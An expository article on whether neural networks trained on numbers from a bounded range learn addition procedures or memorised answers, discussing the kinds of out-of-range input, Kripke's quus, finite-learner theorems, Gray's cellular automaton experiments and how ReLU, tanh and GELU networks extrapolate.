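# Neural Networks and Unseen Numbers: Learned Procedures and Memorised Answers

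## Operands, training ranges and the ways a test input can be new

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, and it learns a skill such as addition from worked examples. No training set can hold every number, so the examples come from a bounded range, and the trained network eventually receives a number that none of them contained. Some networks still give the right answer because they have learned a procedure, a short series of steps that works for numbers of any size. Others go wrong as soon as the numbers fall outside the training range, and have learned something closer to a table of stored sums. The two kinds of network can be very hard to distinguish on the usual tests.

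### How a network comes to add

The weights sit in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the total through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The results become inputs to the next layer. The weights start out random, and so do the answers. Training takes an example, say 42 + 57 with the answer 99, and computes the loss, a number that grows with the error. It then computes the gradient, a list of slopes showing how the loss would change if each weight alone rose slightly. Training then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the cycle over many thousands of examples. Nothing in the cycle refers to addition itself. Any set of weights that gives right answers on the training examples has a low loss, whatever answers it gives for other numbers.

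Some networks receive a number as a magnitude, a single input equal to the number. Language models receive text, which a program first splits into tokens, the items of a fixed vocabulary. Depending on the model, 57 may be one token or two, 5 and 7. The network represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding, and training adjusts the embeddings along with the other weights. Most current language models are transformers, networks in which the computation at each position in the text can use information from earlier positions.

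Addition of whole numbers from 0 to 99 is a convenient running example. An operation's operands are the numbers it acts on, so the operands of 42 + 57 are 42 and 57. Each operand has 100 possible values, which gives 10,000 ordered pairs, counting 42 + 57 and 57 + 42 separately. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) used this set in *Case-Based or Rule-Based* to study GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and Shintani (2026) used it in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* to train a very small transformer from scratch. The sums can be arranged in a square with 100 rows and 100 columns, where the cell at row 42 and column 57 holds 99. The training range is the set of operand values that occur in the training examples, here 0 to 99 or some part of it.

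### Four kinds of new input

"New" can mean several things for a test problem, and they differ a good deal in difficulty.

| Kind of new input | Example, with training on 0 to 99 | What training did contain |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen pair | 42 + 57, missing on its own | 42 and 57, each in many other sums |
| Unseen operand inside the span | 42 + 57, when every sum with 57 is missing | 56, 58 and all the other values |
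| Value above the range | 42 + 157 | only values up to 99 |
| Longer input | 042 + 057, or 42 + 57 + 31 | the same values in a shorter format |

Removing 57 everywhere deletes 199 pairs, because its row and column contain 100 each and share 57 + 57. That is under 2% of the data, but it can matter more than removing thousands of pairs at random. Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, compare learning to add with matrix completion, the problem of filling in a table's missing entries from the remaining ones. Completion methods need fairly few entries for an addition table because its pattern is simple, but they cannot recover the sums for a number whose row and column are both empty. A network that gives each number its own token has a similar problem, because training never adjusts the embedding of 57 as an operand. A network that reads digits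 has at least been trained on the 5 and the 7 in other numbers.

*Can neural networks do arithmetic?* (Testolin, 2023) surveys a literature in which a test on held-out values within the training range counts as interpolation, and only a test on values outside it counts as extrapolation. Under this convention, a test on the missing 57 is interpolation however the network receives numbers. The gap is often harmless for a network that receives magnitudes, because 57 lies between 56 and 58. But if each number is a separate token, the tokens have no order until training gives them one, so the position of 57 between 56 and 58 means little.

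Value extrapolation means answering correctly on operands larger or smaller than any in training, and length extrapolation means answering correctly on inputs with more digits, symbols or steps. In decimal notation the two usually occur together, because the first number above 99 is also the first with three digits, but value extrapolation can be tested without longer inputs. In *Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension*, Fujisawa and Kanai (2022) trained small networks on operands from 500 to 1,500 and tested them on pairs from 0 to 2,500 in which at least one operand was outside the training range. A test sum like 1,200 + 1,900 contains a new value but no extra digit. A sequence-to-sequence network, an older design that reads the whole problem and then writes the answer symbol by symbol, scored 99.92% inside the training range and 1.34% outside it. A transformer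 scored 85.99% and 13.45%, and its successes outside the range were on problems whose sums fell between 1,000 and 3,000, the range of sums in training. These networks had about three million weights, so the figures don't set a limit on larger systems, but they suggest that an unfamiliar operand is easier to handle when the answer is familiar.

Shintani tested the opposite combination, extra length with no new values. The network trained on all 10,000 sums in a two-digit format, such as 49+07=056, and was then tested on the same sums with an extra leading zero in each number, as in 049+007=0056. The share of exact answers fell from 92% to 0.08%. The network had already seen every pair of operands, so the change of layout was enough to cause the drop. An experimenter who tested only real three-digit numbers would have seen a similar collapse and might well have blamed the larger values.

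A test problem can be longer than the training problems in more than one way. Testolin describes a widely used set of mathematics problems with separate extrapolation tests for larger numbers, more numbers in one problem and longer chains of operations.

### What a random split tests

The standard way to test a network is to shuffle the examples, train on most of them, perhaps 80%, and test on the rest. With the 10,000 sums, this puts about 159 of the 199 pairs that contain 57 into training. A number is an unseen operand only if all of its pairs land in the test set, and the chance that this happens for any of the hundred numbers is less than 1 in 10<sup>137</sup>. The test set also contains no operand above 99 and no input longer than those in training. A random split therefore tests only unseen pairs, not the other three kinds of new input.

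Even the unseen pairs are not very new. If 42 + 57 is in the test set, its reverse, 57 + 42, is in training four times out of five. Its four nearest neighbours are 41 + 57, 43 + 57, 42 + 56 and 42 + 58, and all four are missing from training in only about one case in 600. Their answers are 98, 100, 98 and 100, so a model that averages them gets 99 without adding 42 to 57. Hu and colleagues give evidence that this matters in practice. GPT-2 reached 100% on a random split with 70% of the data for training, but it failed in the interior of a connected block of pairs that they had held out.

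A random split rules out pure memorisation, because a table that only stores the training sums fails on unseen pairs. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) reports that such a table got 79 of 8,939 unseen pairs right on addition modulo 113 (the remainder when the sum is divided by 113), which is the rate expected by chance. A network that passes must do more than retrieve stored answers, but it may be either adding or guessing well from nearby cases.

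### Table entries and unit rules

The term "memorised mapping" therefore has to cover both answers retrieved from stored input-output pairs and answers based on similar stored cases, as long as they are produced without any intermediate result. A procedure is a finite set of small steps that, applied repeatedly, gives the answer for any operand. The two differ clearly in how much they have to store.

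An *n*-digit operand, with leading zeros allowed, can take 10<sup>n</sup> values, so a table of every pair of operands needs 10<sup>n</sup> × 10<sup>n</sup> = 10<sup>2n</sup> entries. That is 10,000 entries for two-digit operands and ten billion for five-digit operands, the number of distinct questions given in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026). For twenty-digit operands it is 10<sup>40</sup>, far more than any training set could contain.

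Column addition needs far less. Each step, starting from the right, adds one digit *a* from the first operand, one digit *b* from the second and a carry *c* that is 0 or 1. The last digit of the total goes into the answer, and a carry of 1 goes to the next column if the total is ten or more. There are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*, however long the operands are. Hu and colleagues call the fact for each combination, for instance that 7 + 8 + 0 gives 5 carry 1, a unit rule.

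For 47 + 58, a memorised mapping looks up row 47, column 58 and returns 105. If that cell is empty, the cells above and below it hold 104 and 106, and the value midway between them is also 105. The procedure adds 7 + 8, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4 + 5 + 1, writes 0 and carries 1. The final carry becomes the leading digit, giving 105. Both methods give the same answer, so this sum cannot distinguish them. For 647 + 258, the table has no row 647, and its closest cell holds 99 + 99 = 198, which is no help. The procedure repeats the same two steps, then adds 6 + 2 + 1 and gets 905.

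Unit rules occur far more often in the training data than table entries. Each pair of operands occurs once among the 10,000 sums. The rule for 7 + 8 without an incoming carry applies in the units column of 100 sums and in the tens column of 55 more. A rule with an incoming carry applies in 45 sums, because 45 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits add up to ten or more. The complete set of two-digit sums therefore contains all 200 rules many times, and a random 80% of it will almost always contain them all too. Shintani checked this with a simple program that assembles answers from the unit rules it finds in the training sums, and it scored 100% on a random split. So if a network trained on the complete set fails with three-digit numbers, a missing unit rule cannot be the reason.

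Hu and colleagues point out that a procedure still depends on memory. Adding 42 and 57 by columns requires two stored facts, 2 + 7 = 9 and 4 + 5 = 9, which are the procedure's unit rules. A network that gives 99 only because it was trained on that sum also has a unit rule, which is the whole sum. They count a network as following rules if the unit rules it needs are finite in number and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover them. This criterion is sensible, but it does little to distinguish procedures from memorised answers on a small range, because a modest training set could hold all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and a complete table of them would pass. It starts to distinguish them once the range can grow.

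Whether a test input is new also depends on what information the learned rule uses. He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, use the word situation for everything that determines a learner's next action, and compare two ways of reversing a string of symbols. The first stores each symbol by its position, so every position beyond the longest training string is new. The second raises a counter as the string comes in and lowers it as the string goes out, and checks only what was recorded when the counter last had its current value. This method has eight possible situations, and a learner using it has encountered all of them by the time it has reversed strings of two symbols. Column addition is like the second method, since the rule for 7 + 8 is the same in every column. However, a network could learn the rule separately for each column, in which case it would need up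 to 200 rules per column and would have none for a column it had never used. Shintani's layout result is consistent with such position-specific learning, because the extra zeros move every digit to a different place in the text.

Heuristics fall between a table and a full procedure. They are partial rules that narrow down the answer on some inputs. For example, two odd operands have an even sum, and two operands between 50 and 59 have a sum between 100 and 118. Enough such heuristics can together determine the right answer throughout the training range without carrying any digits. A full procedure has to repeat its step for every column, but an ordinary network has a fixed number of layers. A looped network gets round this limit by applying the same block of weights repeatedly. A language model can instead use a scratchpad, where it writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

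### What a high score leaves open

A model's test score may be weak evidence of whether it has learned a procedure or memorised answers. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) further trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, on sums of numbers with up to 15 digits. It scored 94.44% on new sums of those lengths, 0.10% on sums with one or two more digits, and zero beyond that. A second version, which received extra numerical information alongside the text, scored 97.69% within the trained lengths and 26.65% just past them. The two versions therefore differed by about three points within the trained lengths but by more than 26 just past them. Neither version's drop proves that the network had memorised its answers. Barman and colleagues note that longer operands test both representing a longer numeral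 and carrying out the addition, and their experiments do not fully separate these abilities.

Researchers therefore also examine the network's internal activity, the values its units take while it processes an input. A probe is a simple model trained to read a quantity, such as the carry, from that activity. A causal intervention changes part of the activity to test whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. A circuit is the subset of a network's components that produces a given behaviour. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, ties each of these to a different question. A successful probe shows that information is present, though the network may not use it. An intervention can show that a component contributes to the answer. Researchers analyse a circuit to find the algorithm that computes the sum from the operands.

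## Whether examples from a bounded range can fix a rule beyond it

Two general arguments suggest that no network, however it is built, should get unseen numbers right. Both are partly true, but neither rules out a network that adds numbers of any size. The first is that examples from a bounded range cannot determine the answers outside it. The second is that neural networks only interpolate, meaning that they answer new problems by their similarity to old ones.

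### Plus and quus

Suppose a network has learned all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and then receives 100 + 100. The underdetermination argument is that infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples, and the loss depends only on a function's outputs for those examples. The examples therefore give no reason to prefer 200 to any other answer, so the network's output must come partly from something else, such as its design, its starting weights or the way it receives numbers.

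The claim about infinitely many functions is easy to prove. For any constant *k*, take the function

*a* + *b* + *k* × *a*(*a* − 1)(*a* − 2)…(*a* − 99).

The function *f*(*a*, *b*) = *a* + *b* + *k* × *a*(*a* − 1)(*a* − 2)…(*a* − 99) equals *a* + *b* for every whole number *a* from 0 to 99, because one of the factors in the product is then zero. When *a* is 100, the product is 100 × 99 × … × 1, so each value of *k* gives a different answer to 100 + 100.

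The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a simpler example in 1982, a function called "quus" that equals plus when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. As He and Wu point out, a child who has only added numbers below 57 has no evidence against quus, yet goes on to add larger numbers correctly. The network in the earlier example has evidence against quus, since 57 + 1 = 58 is in its training set. But a version of quus with 100 in place of 57 fits all 10,000 sums.

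A network that computes plus and one that computes this version of quus have the same loss and the same score on any test set from the training range. But training favours some of the functions that fit over others, because it starts from particular weights and changes them in small steps, and because the network's design can make one function much easier to reach than another, or exclude it completely. The argument therefore shows that a rule for unseen numbers has to come partly from the learner, but it doesn't rule out a learner having one.

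### Which learners a finite set of examples can fix

A theorem by He and Wu addresses what the learner has to contribute. It concerns the learner's situations, meaning everything that determines its next action. They call a quantity in a situation a coordinate if longer inputs keep giving it values that shorter ones never gave, as happens with positions, counts and times. They use the term coincidence for information such as whether two symbols are the same, which is not a coordinate because the answer is yes or no however long the input is.

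By the negative half of the theorem, a learner that uses a coordinate while answering has, for every training size, a twin that behaves identically on all the training inputs and answers differently on some longer one. The proof constructs this twin. For example, if a network uses the position of each digit and has learned to add numbers of up to five digits, its twin is the same network except that it writes a different digit at position seven. The sum of two five-digit numbers has at most six digits, so no training example reaches position seven, and both networks fit the examples equally well. Quus is a twin of this kind, with the size of the operands as its coordinate.

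This half assumes that the learner could have ended up with the twin function. He and Wu take this to be true of large networks. The theorem also gives no probabilities. A network that uses positions might still continue correctly, but the examples would not be the cause.

The positive half is about learners with a finite number of possible situations and actions. Such a learner amounts to a finite table with one action for each situation, so there are only finitely many of them. Each incorrect learner has a shortest input on which it fails, and because there are finitely many such learners, the lengths of these inputs have a maximum. Any learner that is right on every input up to that maximum length is therefore right on every input that its memory can hold.

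Column addition shows how short this length can be. A hypothetical learner can only work through the columns from right to left, looking up each step in a table with an entry for each of the 200 combinations of two digits and a carry. Each entry is one of 20 actions, because the learner writes one of ten digits and either carries or doesn't. That gives 20<sup>200</sup> possible tables, or about 10<sup>260</sup>, and only one of them is addition. One-digit sums reveal every wrong entry without an incoming carry, because both the written digit and the carry appear in the answer. Two-digit sums then reveal every wrong entry with an incoming carry. The 10,000 sums would therefore fix this learner's behaviour for numbers of any length, so it could not learn quus.

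He and Wu also wrote correct procedures for thirteen tasks by hand, ran each on 200 random inputs of every length up to 60, and recorded when new situations stopped appearing.

| Task | Distinct situations | Length by which all had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 8 | 2 |
| Writing a string twice | 22 | 3 |
| Adding two binary numbers | 67 | 9 |
| Evaluating an expression modulo 5 | 505 | 15 |
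| Solving an equation with nested brackets modulo 5 | 1,003 | 49 |

Length here is the number of symbols in the written problem, so 1101+1011 has length 9. The measurements used random inputs, so they could have missed a very rare case.

### Room for another rule

The short lengths in the table are guaranteed to be enough only for a learner that carries out the same procedure internally, with the same stored records and the same movements through memory. Training examples usually contain only questions and answers, so a learner can get the answers right in some other way, for example by holding the whole of each short input in its internal state. Such a learner meets different situations, and only the larger bound from the theorem applies to it.

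That bound grows with the learner's spare capacity. A learner needs little extra capacity to compute the version of quus that departs from addition at 100, since it only has to detect a third digit. A version that departs after a hundred digits needs a counter that goes past a hundred. He and Wu generalise this. If a correct procedure uses *k* internal states, a learner with (*m* + 2)*k* states can run it and count the input symbols at the same time. It can therefore answer correctly on every input of up to *m* symbols and wrongly on inputs of *m* + 1. With a two-state procedure and 200 available states, *m* is 98, so perfect performance on all inputs of up to 98 symbols would not guarantee correct answers on longer ones.

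Modern networks have far more capacity than this, so the theorem guarantees little about them. It also does not address whether training will find a correct learner. He and Wu themselves trained a machine that fitted binary sums of up to ten symbols, one more than the nine in the table, but got none of 256 sums of hundred-bit numbers right.

Earlier guarantees have similar gaps. He and Wu cite a 1993 result by Oncina, García and Vidal on finite-state transducers, machines with finitely many states that turn one string into another. A suitable algorithm can identify such a machine once the sample contains a characteristic set of examples. The algorithm searches for the smallest consistent description in a restricted class, which ordinary network training does not do. For transformers, they cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who proved a guarantee for cases where position information is periodic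 or local, but addition cannot be written in that form.

None of this refutes the underdetermination argument, because the 10,000 sums still fit quus. The column-by-column learner avoids quus only because it cannot represent it. Which rule a real network learns depends on what information it uses and how much capacity it has to represent exceptions.

### The claim that networks only interpolate

The other argument is about networks in particular. Its premise is that a network answers a new problem by interpolation, blending the answers to similar training problems. Interpolation here means predicting from similar cases, wherever they lie, while Testolin's survey uses the word more narrowly for tests inside the training range. For a sum far outside that range, even the most similar training problems have answers very different from the correct one, so if the premise holds, the network must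 get the sum wrong.

The step about distant sums is sound for simple blending, because an average of stored answers can never exceed 198, the largest sum of two whole numbers below 100. The conclusion therefore depends on whether networks can do anything other than blend. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, tested this on a problem where relying on similar cases gives the wrong answer.

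The problem is a cellular automaton, a row of cells containing 0 or 1 that all change together at each step. Under its rule, called XOR, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so the complete rule is a table with eight entries. Gray trained two-layer transformers to predict several successive steps of a row of 101 cells, and hid one entry, for instance that 111 gives 1. Wherever the hidden pattern occurred, the loss excluded the prediction for that cell, so training never supplied the correct output directly.

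Changing any one cell changes the answer, so the three patterns closest to 111, which are 011, 101 and 110, all give 0. A method that copies the nearest case, or takes a vote among the nearest three, therefore wrongly answers 0. A vote among all seven other patterns also gives 0, by four to three, because 000 gives 0 and only 001, 010 and 100 give 1.

Kernel methods, which give every training case a weight that falls with distance, fail too. Suppose each differing cell multiplies a case's weight by *r*, a number between 0 and 1. Count right answers as positive and wrong ones as negative, and the total is

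−3*r* + 3*r*<sup>2</sup> − *r*<sup>3</sup> = (1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> − 1.

This is negative for every such *r*, so no weights of this form give the right answer. Gray proves similar results for several other methods, including decision trees, which sort cases into groups and give each group's majority answer. In any group that contains 111 and some training patterns, wrong answers outnumber right ones by one.

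### What the transformers learned

A network can still learn about the hidden entry from the later errors it causes. If the network predicts 0 where 111 should have given 1, the wrong value becomes part of the input to the next step, where it causes errors in cells that do count towards the loss. Gray compared three ways of training. In soft unrolling, the predicted probabilities become the next input, and gradients pass back through all the steps. In hard unrolling, the predictions are first rounded to 0 or 1, and the gradient through the rounding is approximate. In the third, the network predicts a single step, so no later errors can arise.

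The table gives the results for XOR and for Rule D, a wider rule in which five cells determine the next value and the full rule table has 32 entries. A run counts as a success if it gets at least 70% of the hidden cells right. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Rule and training | Hidden entries | Successful runs | Mean accuracy on hidden cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, soft unrolling, 50 epochs | 1 of 8 | 8 of 80 | 10.6% |
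| XOR, soft unrolling, 220 epochs, on the six entries with no success at 50 | 1 of 8 | 47 of 60 | 71.5% |
| Rule D, soft unrolling | 8 of 32 | 10 of 10 | 96.7% |
| Rule D, hard unrolling | 8 of 32 | 1 of 10 | 65.5% |
| Rule D, single step | 8 of 32 | 0 of 10 | 63.1% |

Always guessing the most common hidden answer would give 62.5% on Rule D, so the single-step networks had learned almost nothing about the hidden entries. However, the proof that similarity fails covers only XOR, while this comparison of training methods used Rule D. Soft unrolling helps but is not essential. On a third rule with one hidden entry, hard unrolling succeeded in 10 of 60 runs on the entries where a vote among the three nearest patterns gives the wrong answer.

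At 220 epochs, the XOR runs succeeded every time on four of the six entries, but only three times in ten on 000 and four times in ten on 111. Gray attributes such split results to networks that learned a different rule that also fits the visible cells. If that is right, some of these networks learned a small-scale version of quus.

Gray examined two networks that got every hidden cell right. Writing the three cells as L, C and R, the exact formula for XOR is

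L + C + R − 2LC − 2LR − 2CR + 4LCR.

A polynomial of this form fitted to the networks' outputs had coefficients between −25.3 and 46.1 on the terms that multiply cells together, close to the exact pattern of −2 and 4 on a larger scale. The fit confirms that the networks compute XOR but shows little about how they do it, because a polynomial with eight coefficients can match any table with eight entries.

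The internal tests are more informative. Probes could read the left and right neighbours from a cell's activity about 75% of the time after the first layer, up from about 52% before it. They could read the XOR value only 57% of the time after the first layer, but 98% after the second. Disabling the first layer cut accuracy on hidden cells to between 13% and 21%, and disabling the second cut it to zero. So the first layer seems to gather the neighbours and the second to combine them. Gray also proves that a single transformer block, with suitable weights, can compute any rule on three neighbouring cells.

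A defender of the interpolation claim could reply that the network interpolates in its internal activity instead of in the raw input. This reply has some support, because decision-tree methods applied to the activity after the transformer layers recovered at least 94% of the hidden answers, which makes it hard to insist that similarity plays no part. But the network must first compute that activity, and if the claim allows any amount of computation before the interpolation, it no longer implies that networks fail on unseen numbers.

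### How far the result reaches

The experiment shows less about unseen numbers than the title might suggest, because the training data contained enough information to work out the hidden entry. Gray checked this with an equation solver, which could determine none of the hidden outputs from one step and all of them from two. There were about 31 equations for every 12.5 unknowns. The transformer inferred a missing fact from its consequences in the data, which simple blending could not do. Sums of numbers below 100, however, include no consequences of what 100 + 100 equals.

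The inputs had also appeared in training. Each cell is 0 or 1, and both values occurred throughout the training data. Even the pattern 111 occurred in the training rows, with only its output missing. This is closer to an unseen pair in the addition table than to an unseen operand, and it does not test value extrapolation.

Gray's second experiment has the same limitation. It used whole numbers from 0 to 63 and chains of two operations, chosen from seven, such as XOR followed by a shift of the binary digits. Training left out one of the 49 possible pairs of operations. The network had to identify the operations from the numbers and write out a calculation that used them. Across all 49 choices of the missing pair, it averaged 41.8% on problems with that pair, while the best similarity-based method averaged 4.3%. Every operation had appeared in other pairs, and the numbers came from the same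 range as in training. On seven representative pairs, a program that built a table for each operation from the training chains and then tried every pair scored at least 99%. So the network could combine familiar operations in a new way, but it used much less of the available information than it could have.

These results show that transformers can do more than blend similar cases, but not whether a network trained on small numbers will learn anything that applies to large ones.

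### Counting the facts a rule needs

Column addition depends on memorised facts, so the presence of memorisation cannot distinguish a procedure from a table of stored answers. Hu and colleagues treat the difference as one of degree, with less to memorise when the unit rules are more basic. Their criterion is that the unit rules form a finite set that training can cover, so the difference can be assessed by counting.

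The number of unit rules needed for addition depends on how much of the number each step handles. If a step adds one digit from each operand in base *B*, with or without an incoming carry, there are 2*B*<sup>2</sup> rules, which is 8 in binary and 200 in decimal. A learner that takes decimal digits two at a time works in base 100 and needs 20,000 rules, and one that takes three at a time needs two million. The complete table of sums for pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 is the half of the base-100 rules that have no incoming carry. A network that had memorised this table would have half the rules it needs to add numbers of any length. It would still need the rules with an incoming carry, and a way to pass the carry along and repeat the step.

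Training data also covers small steps more easily than whole sums. A random sample of 2,000 of the 10,000 two-digit sums has about a 99% chance of including all 200 decimal unit rules, but it leaves 8,000 entries of the full table empty. Even when a rule occurs in the data, a network may not learn it as a separate fact.

The finiteness test is not enough on its own, because quus passes it. The version of quus that departs from addition at 100 needs the 200 unit rules plus a few more facts, such as that a third digit makes the answer 5. It fails the coverage test because the training sums contain no example of those extra facts. A learner with separate rules for each column fails the finiteness test, because every extra column needs its own rules.

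A procedure also needs more than the unit rules. Binary addition has eight unit rules, but the procedure He and Wu wrote for it has 67 situations. It has to match up the digits of two numbers written one after the other and detect where the answer ends. A training set can contain every unit rule many times and still leave a network unable to find the right digits in a longer problem. This may also explain Shintani's result with the extra zeros.

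## What a network computes outside its range when numbers enter as magnitudes

A network that receives numbers as magnitudes has no digits to line up or carries to pass on. Addition is then about the easiest thing it could learn, because *a* + *b* needs only a weight of 1 on each operand, and those weights work for operands of any size. Squaring is much harder because of the shapes that the network's units can make, even though a table of squares for 0 to 99 has 100 entries and a table of sums has 10,000. For the most common kind of unit, these shapes also largely determine the network's output for numbers it wasn't trained on.

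### Straight pieces

That unit is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which replaces negative totals with zero. With one input *x* it outputs max(0, *wx* + *b*), where *w* is a weight and *b* is a bias, a constant that training also adjusts. Its graph is flat on one side of *x* = −*b*/*w* and a sloping straight line on the other. A network with one layer of these units multiplies each unit's output by an output weight and adds the results. The graph of the sum is made of straight pieces, with at most one bend per unit. Extra layers can add many more bends, but the number stays finite, so beyond the last bend the output follows a straight line for ever. With two operands, the pieces are flat facets over regions of the plane, and the outermost regions extend without limit.

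ReLU units can produce *a* + *b* exactly, for instance as max(0, *a* + *b*) − max(0, −*a* − *b*). They cannot produce *x*² exactly even on a short interval, because the curve has no straight parts. Training can only approximate it with short straight pieces joined at bends. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks with twelve ReLU units on *x*² between −3 and 3, using 5, 10, 25 or 150 evenly spaced examples. With more examples, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the bends moved to better places. The number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12.

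### Which line, and how soon

Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that the output of any ReLU network approaches a straight line along every direction, whatever its weights. Their theorem does not determine how far out this happens or which line the output approaches. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, partly answer both questions for networks trained by gradient descent.

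Their Theorem 1 covers a ReLU network with one hidden layer and squared loss, the squared difference between output and answer. It also assumes an idealised setting, the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a particular scale and trains in infinitely small steps. Take any direction **v** from the origin, such as the one in which both operands grow together. Then for every *h* > 0,

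*f*((*t* + *h*)**v**) − *f*(*t***v**) → *β*<sub>**v**</sub>*h* as *t* → ∞,

where the slope *β*<sub>**v**</sub> depends on the direction and the training data. The rate is O(1/*t*), so going ten times as far out cuts the bound on the remaining error in the slope to a tenth.

This rate arises because a hidden unit bends the line only where it switches on or off. Far from the origin, the operands far outweigh the bias, so a unit's state depends almost entirely on the direction. Only units whose weights are nearly at right angles to **v** can still switch, and their share shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*.

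Real networks are finite and often deeper, so Xu and colleagues also measured how straight the outputs were. They trained networks on curved functions such as squares, cosines and square roots, in more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each network they chose 5,000 random directions and took 100 outputs along each, from the edge of the training range to a further ten times its radius. They fitted a straight line to these outputs and computed R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. It was above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases, though they wrote "always" in the main text of the paper. R² distinguishes curves from straight lines less sharply than it might seem, because the true squares over the same stretch would score about 0.96. Still, the result indicates that the outputs of most of the networks became nearly straight as soon as the inputs left the training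 range.

Continuing in a straight line works only if the target is linear too. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the network finds the right line. It assumes the same idealised network, a linear target such as *a* + *b*, and training data drawn from a distribution that covers a connected region reaching in every direction from the origin. As the number of examples grows, the network's output then converges to the target for all inputs, however large. A few examples are enough if they are well chosen. For two operands, the sums for (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) determine addition everywhere. Xu and colleagues checked this version by computing the infinitely wide network directly on 100 such training sets, and the error was zero to machine precision.

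These theorems also show how a learner can supply the part of a rule that the examples leave open. In the idealised setting, training selects the function that fits the examples with the smallest norm, a measure of the size of its coefficients. When the data cover every direction, that function is the linear one, and a function like quus has a larger norm. The trained network's output is still a combination of the training answers weighted by similarity, but the weights can be negative and can grow with the operand. The output can therefore fall outside the range of the training answers, which an average cannot do.

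The sums from 0 to 99 do not meet the condition as they stand, because they contain no negative operands and so cover only a quarter of the directions. When Xu and colleagues restricted some inputs to positive values, or held one constant, the networks often extrapolated badly. But the test inputs were both positive and negative, so these failures do not show how the networks would do on larger positive numbers alone. The sums can be made to meet the condition by subtracting 49.5 from each operand and 99 from each answer, so that the data surround the origin. Whether the theorem applies can therefore depend on preprocessing that is unrelated to addition.

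### Squaring beyond the training range

Suppose a ReLU network learns *x*² from values between 0 and 10. At the edge the curve has height 100 and slope 20, so a network that fits it well continues along 20*x* − 100. At 20 this gives 300, where the true square is 400. At 100 it gives 1,900, where the true square is 10,000. The shortfall is

*x*² − (20*x* − 100) = (*x* − 10)²,

which depends only on the distance past the edge. At 11 it is just 1 in 121, so a test slightly outside the range could easily miss the problem.

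A better fit inside the range barely improves the values outside it. If the network joins points on the curve spaced *h* apart with straight lines, the largest error between them is *h*²/4, and the last line has slope 20 − *h*.

| Pieces between 0 and 10 | Largest error inside | Output at 20 | Output at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 290 | 1,810 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 299 | 1,891 |
| 1,000 | 0.000025 | 299.9 | 1,899.1 |
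| True square | 0 | 400 | 10,000 |

Going from 10 pieces to 1,000 makes the network 10,000 times as accurate inside the range but brings its output at 100 only about 1% closer to the truth. The best possible line with a given number of pieces has half the error in the table. Trained networks place their pieces less well than that. In 24 runs by Rocha and colleagues, the largest error inside the range was between 1.3 and 14.9 times the minimum possible.

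### Other activation functions

Each unit applies an activation function to its total, and the choice of function affects how the network's output continues outside the training range. Tanh and sigmoid are S-shaped curves that level off on both sides. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU common in transformers, multiplies the total by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that total.

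| Activation | One unit far from zero | Network trained on *x*², far outside its range |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | flat on one side, straight slope on the other | a straight line on each side |
| tanh, sigmoid | flat on both sides | levels off |
| GELU | nearly flat on one side, nearly straight slope on the other | nearly always a sloping line on each side |
| Cosine | repeats | stays within fixed bounds |
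| Square, one hidden layer | grows as a square | can continue *x*² correctly |
| Square, three hidden layers | grows as a square | can grow as fast as *x*<sup>8</sup> |

A second theorem by Ziyin and colleagues shows that a tanh network's output approaches a constant as the input grows in any given direction. That constant can differ from the correct answer at the edge of the training range. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on *x*² between −3 and 3, where the curve ends at 9, and its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

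A GELU network fitted to *x*² usually diverges on both sides, even though each unit flattens on one side. Units with positive input weights rise to the right, units with negative input weights rise to the left, and fitting *x*² normally takes both. In a network of 64 units, Rocha and colleagues counted 34 with positive weights and 30 with negative weights. Far from zero, the network's slope was 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. It gave about 1,100 at 200 and 1,180 at −200, where the true square is 40,000. Of fifteen networks of different widths, fourteen diverged on both sides. Between −6 and 6, the GELU network followed the curve better than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did, because two opposing lines approximate a parabola tolerably well over a short stretch.

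Squaring units work because the target is a function they can form. Xu and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer of these units, trained on values between −1 and 1, extrapolated quadratic targets well to test values between −5 and 5. Deeper networks did not, because each added layer doubles the exponent. Tanh networks similarly extrapolated tanh and little else, and only when the training range included the part where the curve levels off. The right activation can therefore make a network extrapolate correctly, but choosing it requires knowing the shape of the target.

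### Targets that repeat

Some simple properties of whole numbers are periodic. The last digit repeats every ten numbers, and odd and even numbers alternate. A ReLU network that receives magnitudes might therefore add numbers of any size correctly but be unable to give the last digit of a number far above its training range, because its output must become a straight line as the input grows. A tanh network can't give the last digit that far out either, because its output levels off to a constant.

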